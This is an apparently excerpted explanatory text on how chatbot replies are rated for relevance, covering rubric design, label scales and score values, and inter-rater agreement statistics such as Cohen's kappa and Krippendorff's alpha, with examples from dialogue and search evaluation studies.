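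A rater's guess could still be good. In two studies by Janes that Saracevic reviews, outside judges often agreed with the people who had made the original requests. In one study, they agreed on 57% of ratings for one topic and 72% for another. Other guesses are worse. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read 175 pairs of dialogues and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same." The two annotators for each pair agreed only 47.4% of the time. If there was a right answer, at least one of them was wrong about the user whenever they disagreed.

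Guessing also has a reasonable defense. The chatbot usually has little more information than the rater does, so it seems unfair to mark it down for missing a purpose that nobody stated. On this view, the rater should judge whether the reply was sensible given the information available to the chatbot. "Which tablets do you take?" then scores very well, because it addresses the uncertainty. This is a good standard for comparing chatbots, but it measures how well they handle unclear requests, and the particular user may still not get a relevant answer.

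By this argument, relevance scores still have some value, but for anything beyond topic, a score holds only for the asker the evaluator has assumed. Evaluators can specify the asker, ask the users themselves, or make narrower claims.

### Stating the purpose

An evaluator can write the asker's purpose into the rubric. For the ibuprofen question it might read, "The user has a headache, is not medically trained and wants to know whether to take a tablet now." Raters would then have a clear reason to fail the definition.

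Malaviya and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions and answers that supplied the context missing from a query. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has hypertension. People and judge models then compared pairs of replies with and without this context. Context raised agreement by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people and 3 to 10 among judge models. It also made raters less likely to justify their choices by surface features such as style, and it sometimes reversed which of two models ranked higher.

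Search researchers have long done something similar for human assessors. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual US evaluation of search systems, traditionally gives assessors a "topic" with a title, a description of what the user wants and a narrative that often states what counts as relevant. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models also benefit from a full topic. They used queries that TREC had taken from Bing's search logs for its 2019 and 2020 tests. These queries had no descriptions or narratives, so the researchers had language models write both. Four judge models then labeled documents for relevance, given different amounts of this information.

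| What the judge models saw | Agreement, 2019 | Agreement, 2020 | Labeled relevant, 2019 | Labeled relevant, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 0.39 | 0.43 | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Query and description | 0.42 | 0.46 | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Query and narrative | 0.44 | 0.47 | 60.1% | 51.5% |
| Query, description and narrative | 0.43 | 0.49 | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Human assessors' labels | – | – | 44.3% | 31.7% |

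The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa values, where 1 is perfect agreement among the judges and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With a full topic, the judge models agreed more and labelled fewer documents relevant, though still many more than the human assessors did. The narrative accounted for most of the change, which suggests that explicit criteria help a judge model more than a general description of the need.

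Greater agreement among the judges doesn't show that they had found the right purpose. Keller and colleagues also compared the labels of their main judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with the human labels, using Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two sets of labels. When the judge saw only the query, agreement was 0.41 on the 2019 queries and 0.39 on the 2020 queries. With a topic that a model had written from the query alone, it was 0.37 and 0.40. When the topic's writer had also seen one relevant and one non-relevant document, it was 0.46 and 0.45. Elaborating on the query therefore added little or nothing without examples of what was and wasn't relevant, which an evaluator may not have for a new question.

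The human assessors were not the Bing users either, so a judge model that agrees with them on these queries is matching another outsider's reading. In Robust04, an older collection, the assessors who wrote the topics also judged the documents, so the labels are closer to the asker's own judgment. On that collection, the main judge model reached 0.56 with the human-written topics and at best 0.44 with machine-written ones. Keller and colleagues also warn that nobody can infer the need behind a topic from the topic itself, since different needs can produce similar topics and labels.

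Stating the purpose has drawbacks. Someone has to write it, and the score then applies to the asker they described, who may be unlike the real ones. The evaluator must also decide whether to give the chatbot the same information. If only the raters know about the user's hypertension, they will mark a chatbot down for failing to guess it. More detail may not help. Saracevic cites a study of 28 people judging newspaper articles, in which longer task descriptions took more time but didn't noticeably change agreement.

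### Asking the users

Users know why they asked, so an evaluator can have them rate the replies. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for simulated users, gives some evidence that knowing the user's need helps a rater judge the result. A language model played each user, with a full account of that user's need, and rated the result. Its ratings separated successes from failures better than those of two people and a separate judge model outside the conversation.

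A simulated user has only the purpose that the evaluator supplied, and in the medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, simulated patients were a poor guide to real people. Real users bring their own purposes, but testing with them costs more and requires new conversations for each new chatbot.

Users know what they need better than they know the correct answer, so someone who believes a false answer may rate it highly. Users' expectations can also affect their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an experiment that varied how researchers presented language models to participants, concluded that user evaluations reflect expectations more than performance. An evaluator who asks users whether a reply met their need should therefore have someone else check whether it was true.

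### Claiming only topical relevance

The simplest response is to claim only that a reply is on topic. A rater can usually tell from the transcript whether a reply is about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, whoever asked. Saracevic calls topical relevance "weak relevance" and points out that decades of search evaluations relied on it and still led to much better search systems.

Topical relevance may be less useful for evaluating chatbots than search engines, because a search engine's user can skip a useless document and read the next one, while a chatbot's user often gets a single reply. A definition and a false "yes" can both pass a topical test, while an indirect answer such as "I have an exam tomorrow" may fail one. A topical score can detect when a chatbot answers a question about ibuprofen with a fact about penicillin. To find out whether users can act on the replies, an evaluator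 needs either a description of the person asking or real users, plus a separate score for correctness.

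## Turning relevance into a graded score

Raters who share a definition of relevance still need labels to record their judgments, and any set of labels captures some differences between replies and misses others. If the evaluator converts the labels to numbers, the choice of numbers can change which chatbot scores higher.

### What each kind of label records

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
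|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether a reply passes a threshold | How far above or below the threshold it falls |
| Three labels, such as related, partly related and not related | Whether a reply is good, bad or in between | The different reasons for landing in between |
| 1 to 5 | A finer order | Any guarantee that two raters mean the same by a 4 |
| 0 to 100 | Very small differences, if raters can perceive them | A clear meaning for most of the numbers |
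| Choice between two replies or conversations | Which one is better | How much better it is, and whether either is good |

A yes-or-no relevance judgment can treat very different documents alike. In *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) noted that the TREC search evaluation counted a document as relevant if even one sentence bore on the request. Their companion paper, *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation* (2002), used judgments from six master's students who had regraded documents on four levels. Across 20 search topics, the students graded 20% of the relevant documents as highly relevant and 31% as fairly relevant. The other 49% were marginal, meaning that they pointed to the topic but added nothing to the wording of the request.

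Five-point ratings allow finer distinctions, but people don't always make them. In the 2017 Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for university teams, users talked with a chatbot and then rated how they felt about speaking with it again, from one to five stars. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents* that these ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, which is large for a scale that spans only four. They also ran five small studies in which people rated three chatbots each. People gave several chatbots the same score even though they had a clear order of preference, which pairwise comparisons would have recorded.

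The wording of the question matters too. Alexa users gave an average of 3 stars, while a recruited group gave 2.4 when asked to rate how engaging their conversations were.

A middle label can also disappear before publication. Venkatesh and colleagues described some replies as "weakly coherent", such as when a user asks for an opinion on the Mars mission and the reply discusses space exploration without giving one. But they published an error rate, the number of incoherent replies divided by the number of utterances, in which a weakly coherent reply either counts as an error or doesn't.

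### Ordinal and interval scales

The labels "not related", "partly related" and "related" form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but no defined distances between them. Temperature in degrees Celsius, by contrast, is an interval scale, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Writing the labels as 0, 1 and 2 makes them look like an interval scale, but the numbers don't measure how much better a related reply is than a partly related one.

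Averaging the numbers assumes that the steps between them are equal. One related reply and one unrelated reply average 1, and so do two partly related replies. An evaluator who treats these results as equal assumes that partly helping two users is as good as fully helping one and not helping the other. That may be true for some chatbots, but the raters did not make that judgment. A five-point scale has the same problem, since the step from 1 to 2 might separate useless replies from barely useful ones, while the step from 4 to 5 might separate good replies from slightly more polished ones.

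An evaluator can avoid the assumption by reporting the share of replies under each label, or the median, which is the label of the middle reply when all are sorted from worst to best. Going back to yes-or-no scores doesn't avoid it. Järvelin and Kekäläinen conceded that any number for the difference between two relevant documents is arbitrary, but pointed out that treating the documents as equally relevant is also arbitrary, and harder to justify.

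### The Qur'an chatbot

Abu Shawar and Atwell used a three-label scale to evaluate a chatbot they had built from the Qur'an in Arabic and English. If a user entered a whole verse, the chatbot replied with the next verse of the same chapter. Otherwise, it looked for the most significant word in the message and used it to choose which verses to return. For example, it answered "How shall I pray?" with every verse containing the word "pray".

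For the test, they took random sentences from Islamic websites and entered them as messages. They gave the resulting transcripts, which had 67 turns, to five Muslim and six non-Muslim students and asked them to label each turn:

- Related: the answer was correct and on the same topic as the input.
- Partially related: the answer was not correct, but it was on the same topic.
- Not related: the answer was not correct and was on a different topic.

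The chatbot gave no answer on four turns, so the results cover the other 63. The Muslim students labeled 58% of the answers "not related", and the non-Muslim students about half. Leaving out the four empty turns makes the chatbot look slightly better, since counting them as "not related" would raise the figures to about 61% and 53%.

Abu Shawar and Atwell suggested two reasons for the difference between the groups. The Qur'an's traditional Arabic is hard to interpret without knowing certain words and the story behind each verse, and the English translation alone is not enough to judge whether a verse is related, especially for non-Muslims without that background.

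These reasons could explain why the groups differed, but not why the Muslim students were stricter. Someone who knows the story behind a verse might label more answers related because they see connections that others miss, or fewer because they see that two passages that share a word concern different matters. Only the second effect fits the result, and the study didn't test for either. The gap could also come from a single person. If four of the Muslim students had rejected 50% of the answers and the fifth had rejected 90%, their average would be 58%.

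A more basic problem is that the labels combine whether the answer is on topic with whether it is correct.

| | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Related | No label |
| Not correct | Partially related | Not related |

No label fits a correct answer on a different topic, such as the indirect reply "I have an exam tomorrow". A rater would have to call it related and ignore the topic, or call it not related and ignore that it answers the question. Two raters who understood the reply identically could therefore give it labels from opposite ends of the scale.

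The middle label is also odd because it means "wrong, but on topic". The false "yes" about ibuprofen would be "partially related" and the fact about penicillin "not related", so the reply that could harm the user gets the better label, which is the wrong order for an evaluator who cares about safety. Separate scores for topic and correctness would fix both problems.

### How the values can decide the winner

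Suppose the labels are in a sensible order and raters have used them to score two invented chatbots, System A and System B. System A gives either related or unrelated replies, while System B mostly gives partly related ones.

| | Related | Partly related | Not related | Average with values 2, 1, 0 | Average with values 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| System B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

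With values of 2, 1 and 0, System B averages 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.1, above System A's 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If a related reply is worth 3 instead of 2, the same replies and raters' labels give System B an average of 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.3, below System A's 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Dividing each average by the highest possible score makes the cause easier to see. System A scores 0.5 either way, while System B drops from 0.55 to 0.43 because a partly related reply is now worth a third of a related one instead of half. The two systems tie when a partly related reply is worth 3/7 (about 43%) of a related one. An evaluator can therefore ask whether the chatbot's users would value a partly related reply at more or less than that. It might be worth more on a help page, where a user can easily ask a follow-up question, and less when the user has only one chance to get an answer.

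Yes-or-no labels don't settle which system is better. System A wins by 50% to 20% if only related replies count as a "yes", but System B wins by 90% to 50% if partly related replies count too. When one system is ahead at both thresholds, it has the higher average under any values that rise from the worst label to the best, so the evaluator needn't defend a particular choice. When the lead changes between thresholds, as it does here, the evaluator should publish the share of replies with each label and explain the choice of values.

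Comparing replies in pairs doesn't require anyone to choose values for the labels, but it still treats every win as equal. If someone draws one reply at random from each system, System B's has the better label 45% of the time, System A's does 40% of the time, and they tie 15% of the time. System B wins narrowly, but it gets as much credit for beating an unrelated reply with a partly related one as with a fully related one.

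### What carries over from search evaluation

Search researchers use both kinds of values. *Flavors of NDCG* sets out two versions of a common measure of search results, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In the first, a document's value is its grade. In the second, the value is 2 raised to the power of the grade, minus 1, so grades of 2, 1 and 0 become 3, 1 and 0. A document graded 3 is therefore worth seven times as much as one graded 1 in the second version, compared with three times in the first.

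The rest of nDCG deals with the order of the results. In the version that Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed, the evaluator takes each document's value, called its gain, and divides it by the logarithm of its rank, because users are less likely to read documents further down. The first document keeps its full value:

DCG = G₁ + G₂ / log₂ 2 + G₃ / log₂ 3 + …

In their example, the first three results have gains of 3, 2 and 3. Dividing the second gain by log₂ 2, which is 1, and the third by log₂ 3, which is about 1.58, gives a total of 3 + 2 + 1.89 = 6.89. The evaluator then works out the total for an ideal list, with the most relevant documents in the collection at the top. If the collection has at least three documents with a gain of 3, the ideal total is 3 + 3 + 1.89 = 7.89. Dividing 6.89 by 7.89 gives a score of 0.87.

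Only the gains carry over to a single chatbot reply, because one reply has no rank to discount and no ideal list to compare with. A search collection contains a fixed set of documents, but nobody can list every good reply to a message. An evaluator could divide by the value of the top label, as in the example of Systems A and B, but dividing every system's score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The discount might still be useful if a chatbot gave several answers in order or a ranked list of sources.

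The choice of gains affects scores for real search results as well as invented ones. Järvelin and Kekäläinen scored five TREC entries on 20 topics. When all relevant documents had equal gains, one entry was slightly ahead of another, with average nDCG scores of 0.292 and 0.287. When marginal, fairly relevant and highly relevant documents had gains of 1, 10 and 100, the first entry fell behind, 0.211 to 0.236. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this reversal may be noise. But the steep gains also revealed a significant difference between two entries that equal gains had not. Järvelin and Kekäläinen recommended trying several sets of gains, from flat to steep, and an evaluator can do the same with a chatbot's labels with very little extra work.

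### Sensibleness and specificity

Some researchers have tried to replace a single vague scale with more concrete questions. One early attempt was *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper that introduced Google's chatbot Meena. Raters first decided whether a reply made sense in context, without contradicting anything said earlier. If it did, they decided whether it was specific to that context. The chatbot's score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

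The second question stops bland replies from getting full marks. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who says "I love Eurovision". The reply "Me too" is sensible but would suit many other remarks, so it gets no credit for specificity. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" gets credit for both sensibleness and specificity.

The Meena researchers tested the idea with GenericBot, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a language model. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so DialoGPT had the higher average, 51% to 35%. That average weights sensibleness and specificity equally, but DialoGPT would still score higher as long as specificity made up more than about 17% of the score.

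Averaging the two percentages, though, brings back the assumption of equal steps. Because only sensible replies can be specific, each reply earns 0, one half or 1, as on a three-point scale. Reporting the percentages separately avoids this assumption, and a developer can see whether the problem is replies that don't make sense or replies that are too vague.

By 2022, Thoppilan and colleagues had added a third yes-or-no label for Google's newer chatbot models, because a reply could be sensible and specific but not much use. Their example was answering "How do I throw a ball?" by saying that you pick it up and then throw it. The new label, interestingness, was for replies that were witty, insightful or likely to catch someone's attention. A fluent false answer could still earn all three labels, so they separately measured how many of the replies that made factual claims had support from authoritative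 sources. In tests of particular applications, they counted a reply as helpful only if the user found it both correct and useful.

Later researchers kept the word "sensible" but changed its meaning. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024), annotators rated sensibleness on a five-point scale, based on whether they could understand the reply's meaning. That standard is much easier to meet than making sense in context, since "Penicillin is an antibiotic" is understandable even as a reply to a question about ibuprofen. Three of the models scored between 0.84 and 0.85 out of 1. When almost every reply meets the standard, the rating can do little to distinguish good chatbots from better ones.

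### Counting specific behaviors

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) went further and broke quality into 16 yes-or-no labels for things a reply might do. Its method, ABC-Eval, has separate labels for replies that ignore what the user just said and replies that interrupt the current topic with unrelated information, but no single label for relevance. Other labels cover following up on the user's last message, changing the topic, contradicting an earlier statement, getting a fact wrong and reacting badly to someone's emotions.

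To compare this with ordinary ratings, the researchers had 46 undergraduates hold 400 text conversations with four chatbots. The conversations averaged about 30 messages, and the students rated each one afterwards. Paid annotators who had not taken part then labeled behaviors in the transcripts. Before labeling, they practiced on three made-up conversations with feedback, and they could continue only if they made few mistakes on the third. Annotators also scored the same conversations for eight qualities, including relevance, in three more familiar ways: rating each reply from 1 to 5, rating the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and comparing two conversations side by side.

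The behavior labels did better than the ratings overall. Annotators interpreted most of the labels more consistently, and the labels were generally better at predicting how highly the students had rated their own conversations. They also often showed more differences between chatbots. For example, the self-contradiction label showed significant differences in five of the six possible pairs of chatbots, while the 1-to-5 consistency ratings showed them in only two.

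Relevance was an exception. The table shows how many of the six pairs each relevance measure distinguished at the 5% significance level, and how long each method took for a typical conversation. The times cover all the labels in a method, which for ABC-Eval means the reduced set the researchers kept after the study.

| Method | Measure of relevance | Pairs told apart | Median minutes per conversation |
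|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval | Ignores the user | 2 | 15.2 |
| ABC-Eval | Irrelevant | 2 | 15.2 |
| 1 to 5, each reply | Relevance | 3 | 19.9 |
| 1 to 5, whole conversation | Relevance | 2 | 2.8 |
| Side-by-side comparison | Relevance | 0 | 4.4 |

One possible reason is that relevance comes in degrees. A rater can give a slightly off-topic reply a 3 on a graded scale, but has to either ignore the fault or count it in full when the only choices are yes and no. The differences in the table are small, though, and come from only four chatbots.

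Behavior labels also give results that are easy to interpret. Finch and colleagues found that about 10% of replies ignored the user and that 10% to 20%, depending on the chatbot, contained something irrelevant. In a 30-message conversation, the chatbot writes about 15 replies, so a user could expect to be ignored once or twice. An average relevance rating of 3.8 doesn't show how often this happens. But an evaluator who wants one overall score still has to decide how many ignored messages are as bad as one false statement, which brings back the problem of choosing values.

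Finch and colleagues recommended keeping the quick rating of the whole conversation to measure overall quality and adding behavior labels to find particular strengths and weaknesses. They selected their chatbots in 2021, and evaluating newer ones might require different labels, since a behavior that rarely occurs can't distinguish between systems.

### Relevance from 0 to 100

DSTC-12, a 2025 research competition, tested whether automatic methods could reproduce people's scores for whole conversations. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how undergraduates talked with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for about 15 turns, often on a set topic such as finding an apartment, and then filled in a survey. One of the ten qualities scored was relevance, which required replies to address the context or query well, with information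 that was "pertinent and directly applicable". Entrants developed their methods on 185 scored conversations, and the organizers kept 120 for the test.

The relevance scale nominally ran from 0 to 100. But one team of entrants found that most human scores in the development data lay between 6 and 10, while those in the test data ran from 1 to 10 (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*). Only one person scored each conversation, so nobody could check whether a second person would have used the scale the same way.

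The organizers compared automatic and human scores with Spearman's correlation, which suits ordinal data because it uses only the order of the scores. It is 1 if both sets of scores rank the conversations in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Elizabeth and colleagues trained two kinds of small model to predict the scores, and prompted language models to supply them. They checked each method on part of the development data before the final test.

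| Method | Correlation for relevance, development data | Correlation for relevance, test data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict a number | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Trained to predict a category | 0.71 | −0.28 |
| Prompted language models | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Organizers' baseline, a prompted language model | – | 0.23 |

The organizers' baseline, which scored each quality from 1 to 5, also had the highest average across all ten qualities, at just 0.17. The rules limited entrants to open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

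The organizers ignored minus signs on correlations in the official ranking because they thought some entrants might have scored certain qualities in reverse. As a result, the method with a correlation of −0.28 got more credit for relevance than the baseline with 0.23, even though that method tended to give higher scores to conversations that people found less relevant.

Elizabeth and colleagues suspected that their trained models had overfitted the development data, and they also blamed the inconsistent ranges. Changing the range of every score would not lower a rank correlation, since dividing all the scores by ten leaves their order unchanged. Mixing ranges within one dataset would distort the ranking, because a 9 out of 10 would rank below a 20 out of 100. The development data combined conversations from 2023 and 2024. If raters used different ranges in those two years, a model could have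 predicted the scores well just by recognizing which year's chatbots it was reading. Neither paper tested this explanation.

Mendonça and colleagues thought the correlations probably fell so far for a different reason. All the automatic methods ranked Mistral, a chatbot that appeared under that name only in the test data, much higher than people did.

Clearer instructions may not be enough to make a wide scale work. Elizabeth and colleagues' prompt for relevance described only the two ends of its scale, with 0 for answers that were often irrelevant and 100 for answers that were always relevant. Another team's prompt did describe different score levels, but its correlation for relevance was only 0.07.

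## When raters disagree

An evaluator needs at least two people to label the same replies to find out how much scores depend on the rater. The DSTC-12 competition didn't have two people label the same replies. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of replies to which both raters give the same label, but it can mislead. If 95% of a chatbot's replies are on topic, two raters who label everything "relevant" without reading it will agree every time and miss every off-topic reply.

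### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the raters' agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance. "Chance" here means that each rater uses each label as often as before, but hands the labels out without looking at the replies. Suppose Rater A calls a share *a* of the replies relevant and Rater B calls a share *b* relevant. By chance, both would say "relevant" for *ab* of the replies and "not relevant" for (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of them, so the expected agreement is:

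pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the observed agreement is pₒ, the raters have beaten chance by pₒ − pₑ. Perfect agreement would beat it by 1 − pₑ. Kappa divides the actual improvement by the largest possible one:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The table applies this to two invented sets of 100 replies.

| | Mostly relevant replies | Evenly mixed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say relevant | 80 | 45 |
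| Only Rater A says relevant | 8 | 8 |
| Only Rater B says relevant | 7 | 7 |
| Neither says relevant | 5 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the mostly relevant set, Rater A says "relevant" 88 times and Rater B 87 times. The expected agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.781, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. In the mixed set, the raters say "relevant" 53 and 52 times. The expected agreement is 0.53 × 0.52 + 0.47 × 0.48 = 0.501, so kappa is about 0.70.

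The raters disagreed 15 times in each set. If they had labeled the mostly relevant replies without reading them, they would have disagreed about 22 times, so 15 is only a modest improvement. On the mixed replies, they would have disagreed about 50 times.

Statisticians sometimes call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that the effect becomes evident once more than about 60% of the items belong to one category. Kappa can fall below zero, as it does in one case in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. In the mostly relevant set, if both raters had accepted the five replies they both rejected, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be −0.08.

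Some researchers prefer a statistic called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on how common each label is. AC1 is 0.81 for the mostly relevant set and 0.70 for the other.

The low kappa is still a useful warning. In the mostly relevant set, both raters rejected only five of the 20 replies that either of them rejected. A developer who wanted a list of bad replies to fix would get very different lists from the two raters. In the mixed set, both raters rejected 40 of the 55 replies that either of them rejected. Publishing the four counts lets readers see how much the rejections overlap, whichever statistic the evaluator prefers.

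### Agreement on graded labels

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a graded scale, a rater who says "related" is closer to one who says "partly related" than to one who says "not related". Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, for example with a penalty of 1 for labels one step apart and 2 for those two steps apart. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the raters' total penalty to the total expected by chance.

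In the next example, each rater labels 50 replies related, 30 partly related and 20 not related.

| | Near misses | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 70 | 70 |
| One step apart | 30 | 0 |
| Two steps apart | 0 | 30 |
| Plain kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Weighted kappa, penalties 1 and 2 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Weighted kappa, penalties 1 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, whether raters differ over borderline replies or reach opposite conclusions. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, but its value depends on the penalties chosen. To set them, the evaluator has to decide how far apart the labels are, just as when turning labels into an average score.

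Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and also lets the evaluator choose the penalties. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits large chatbot studies, where each rater usually sees only some of the replies. With two raters and two labels, alpha is usually close to kappa. It is 0.32 for the mostly relevant replies above and 0.70 for the mixed ones.

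### Measured disagreement about chatbots

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, needed human scores to train ADEM, a program that predicts how people will rate a reply. They first tried different questions on crowd workers. In each of two trials, 18 people rated the same 40 replies to Twitter conversations, which gave 153 pairs of raters to compare.

The median kappa was 0.63 for how appropriate a reply was overall and 0.57 for how on-topic it was. It was only 0.12 for how specific the reply was, and 0.05 for how much background information a reader needed to understand the conversation.

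The agreement about topic may be less impressive than it looks, because some raters may have been repeating a general impression of the reply. Raters often gave the same score for topic as for overall quality, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.72. Lowe and colleagues decided to collect only the overall score.

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, give more recent figures. They had language models write both sides of conversations in six languages and selected 100 conversations per language, including many in which another model had detected faults. Annotators with training in linguistics then marked which of eight faults the chatbot had committed. Four of the languages had two annotators each. The table gives their raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha for five of the faults.

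| Fault | English | Chinese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually wrong | 94%, 0.74 | 96%, 0.83 | 96%, 0.80 | 95%, 0.84 |
| Unsafe | 95%, 0.64 | 98%, 0.82 | 96%, 0.58 | 93%, 0.55 |
| Lacks empathy | 91%, 0.48 | 94%, 0.54 | 97%, 0.39 | 90%, 0.39 |
| Irrelevant | 79%, 0.45 | 77%, 0.32 | 92%, 0.39 | 82%, 0.26 |
| Repetitive | 76%, 0.28 | 85%, 0.40 | 97%, 0.39 | 74%, 0.29 |

Agreement about factual errors was high in every language, while agreement about irrelevance was much lower. The French annotators agreed about irrelevance more often than the English ones (92% of the time against 79%), yet their alpha was lower, which is an example of the kappa paradox. The two statistics imply that the French annotators marked only about 7% of conversations as having irrelevant content, compared with about a quarter for the English annotators. Each language had only two annotators and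 some kinds of fault were rare, so small differences between the alphas mean little.

### Why raters disagree

An evaluator can't work out what to fix from an agreement statistic. Clearer instructions will help if the raters interpret the labels differently, but not if some of them aren't reading the replies.

Vague instructions are probably the easiest cause of disagreement to test for, because an evaluator can rewrite them and measure again. After their first trial, Lowe and colleagues suspected that raters found "specific" hard to understand. They instead asked how common the reply was and gave more intuitive examples, and the median kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.31.

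Grades, like questions, can be unclear. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight search researchers relabel documents for the Bing queries that TREC used in its 2019 test. In a pilot with ten queries, the researchers weren't sure what separated the top two of the four grades. They gave the top grade in 11.8% of their labels, compared with 1.5% for the original assessors.

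Even a few careless raters can affect a result. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, showed crowd workers pairs of replies from ten chatbots and asked which was better. On one set of messages, the raters narrowly preferred a basic system called ConvAI2 to Blender, one of the strongest in the study. The researchers looked closely because this was odd, and found 54 cases in which a rater had chosen a clearly worse reply. Seven people had made all 54 choices, and on average they agreed with other raters less often than chance would predict. Lee and colleagues concluded that ConvAI2's narrow win didn't hold up. Similar carelessness could easily go unnoticed when the result is expected.

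Evaluators often try to screen out careless raters. In the main ADEM study, Lowe and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check or whose kappa with other raters was below 0.2. The attention check catches people who aren't reading, but the kappa rule also removes careful people with unusual opinions. It also raises agreement among the remaining raters almost by definition.

When a query lacks context, each rater may imagine a different person asking it. One of the queries in Parry and colleagues' study was "dog day afternoon meaning", which could refer to the phrase or to the film. Another was about types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, from cerebral palsy. One rater imagined someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy wanting to know what to expect. The other rejected nearly every document, having imagined a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types. Fleiss'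 kappa for the three sets of labels on this query was 0.06. Raters may also lack background knowledge, which is one possible reason the two groups of students judged the Qur'an chatbot differently.

Raters can disagree even when they imagine the same user. For a query about whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the main part of Paris, both raters thought the user wanted a distance or a travel time. But only one of them counted documents that described the airport merely as near Paris as partly relevant. Mendonça and colleagues later interviewed several of their annotators, who attributed their disagreements to personal opinion. However, people may not know why they chose a label, and they may find it more comfortable to cite a difference of opinion than to admit a mistake.

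Asking the same person twice can help separate a difference of opinion from inconsistency. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes a 1964 experiment by Resnick and Savage in which 46 technical professionals judged which reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then judged them again a month later. Agreement with their earlier judgments was 54% for people who saw the full documents and 70% for those who saw only citations. They were judging for themselves, so they did not have to guess what someone else needed. Their interests may have changed during the month, but much of the variation probably came from inconsistent judgment.

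### Disagreement as information

It is reasonable to treat disagreement about a factual claim as error, because two raters who choose different labels can't both be right if only one label is correct. Ibuprofen either is or isn't safe with a particular blood pressure tablet, even if the raters are split. Treating all disagreement as error assumes that every reply has one correct label.

A reply often has no single correct label for relevance, because two raters can imagine different askers, like the headache sufferer and the nurse in the ibuprofen example, without either being wrong. In a guide to judging search results, the Stanford NLP Group says that variation between people is "not a problem to be solved", since a search system has to satisfy the same varied people. Averaging the labels into a single score would hide that a reply suits some askers and not others.

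In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) built an evaluation that treats disagreement between raters as part of the result. They had chatbots talk to each other, mixed these conversations with ones between people, and asked two crowd workers to label each speaker as human, bot or unsure. A chatbot that fools one of the two raters has done better than one that fools neither.

To examine this, they calculated how often both raters used a label when one of them did.

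| Speaker | Both say "human" | Both say "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 84% | 33% |
| Blender | 65% | 38% |
| Deliberately weak chatbot | 29% | 85% |

Raters agreed that the weak chatbot was a bot and that the real people were human, but they disagreed more about Blender. Some of this pattern would appear even if the raters' judgments were unrelated, because two people who both say "bot" most of the time will often agree by chance. The agreement figures therefore partly repeat the share of "bot" labels.

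Disagreement is informative here because Deriu and colleagues wanted to measure people's impressions. The same reasoning applies to whether a reply seems kind or whether typical users would find it useful, but not to whether it is true. Even for impressions, an evaluator needs more than two raters per reply to tell whether opinion is divided or one rater was careless.

### Reliable rankings from unreliable labels

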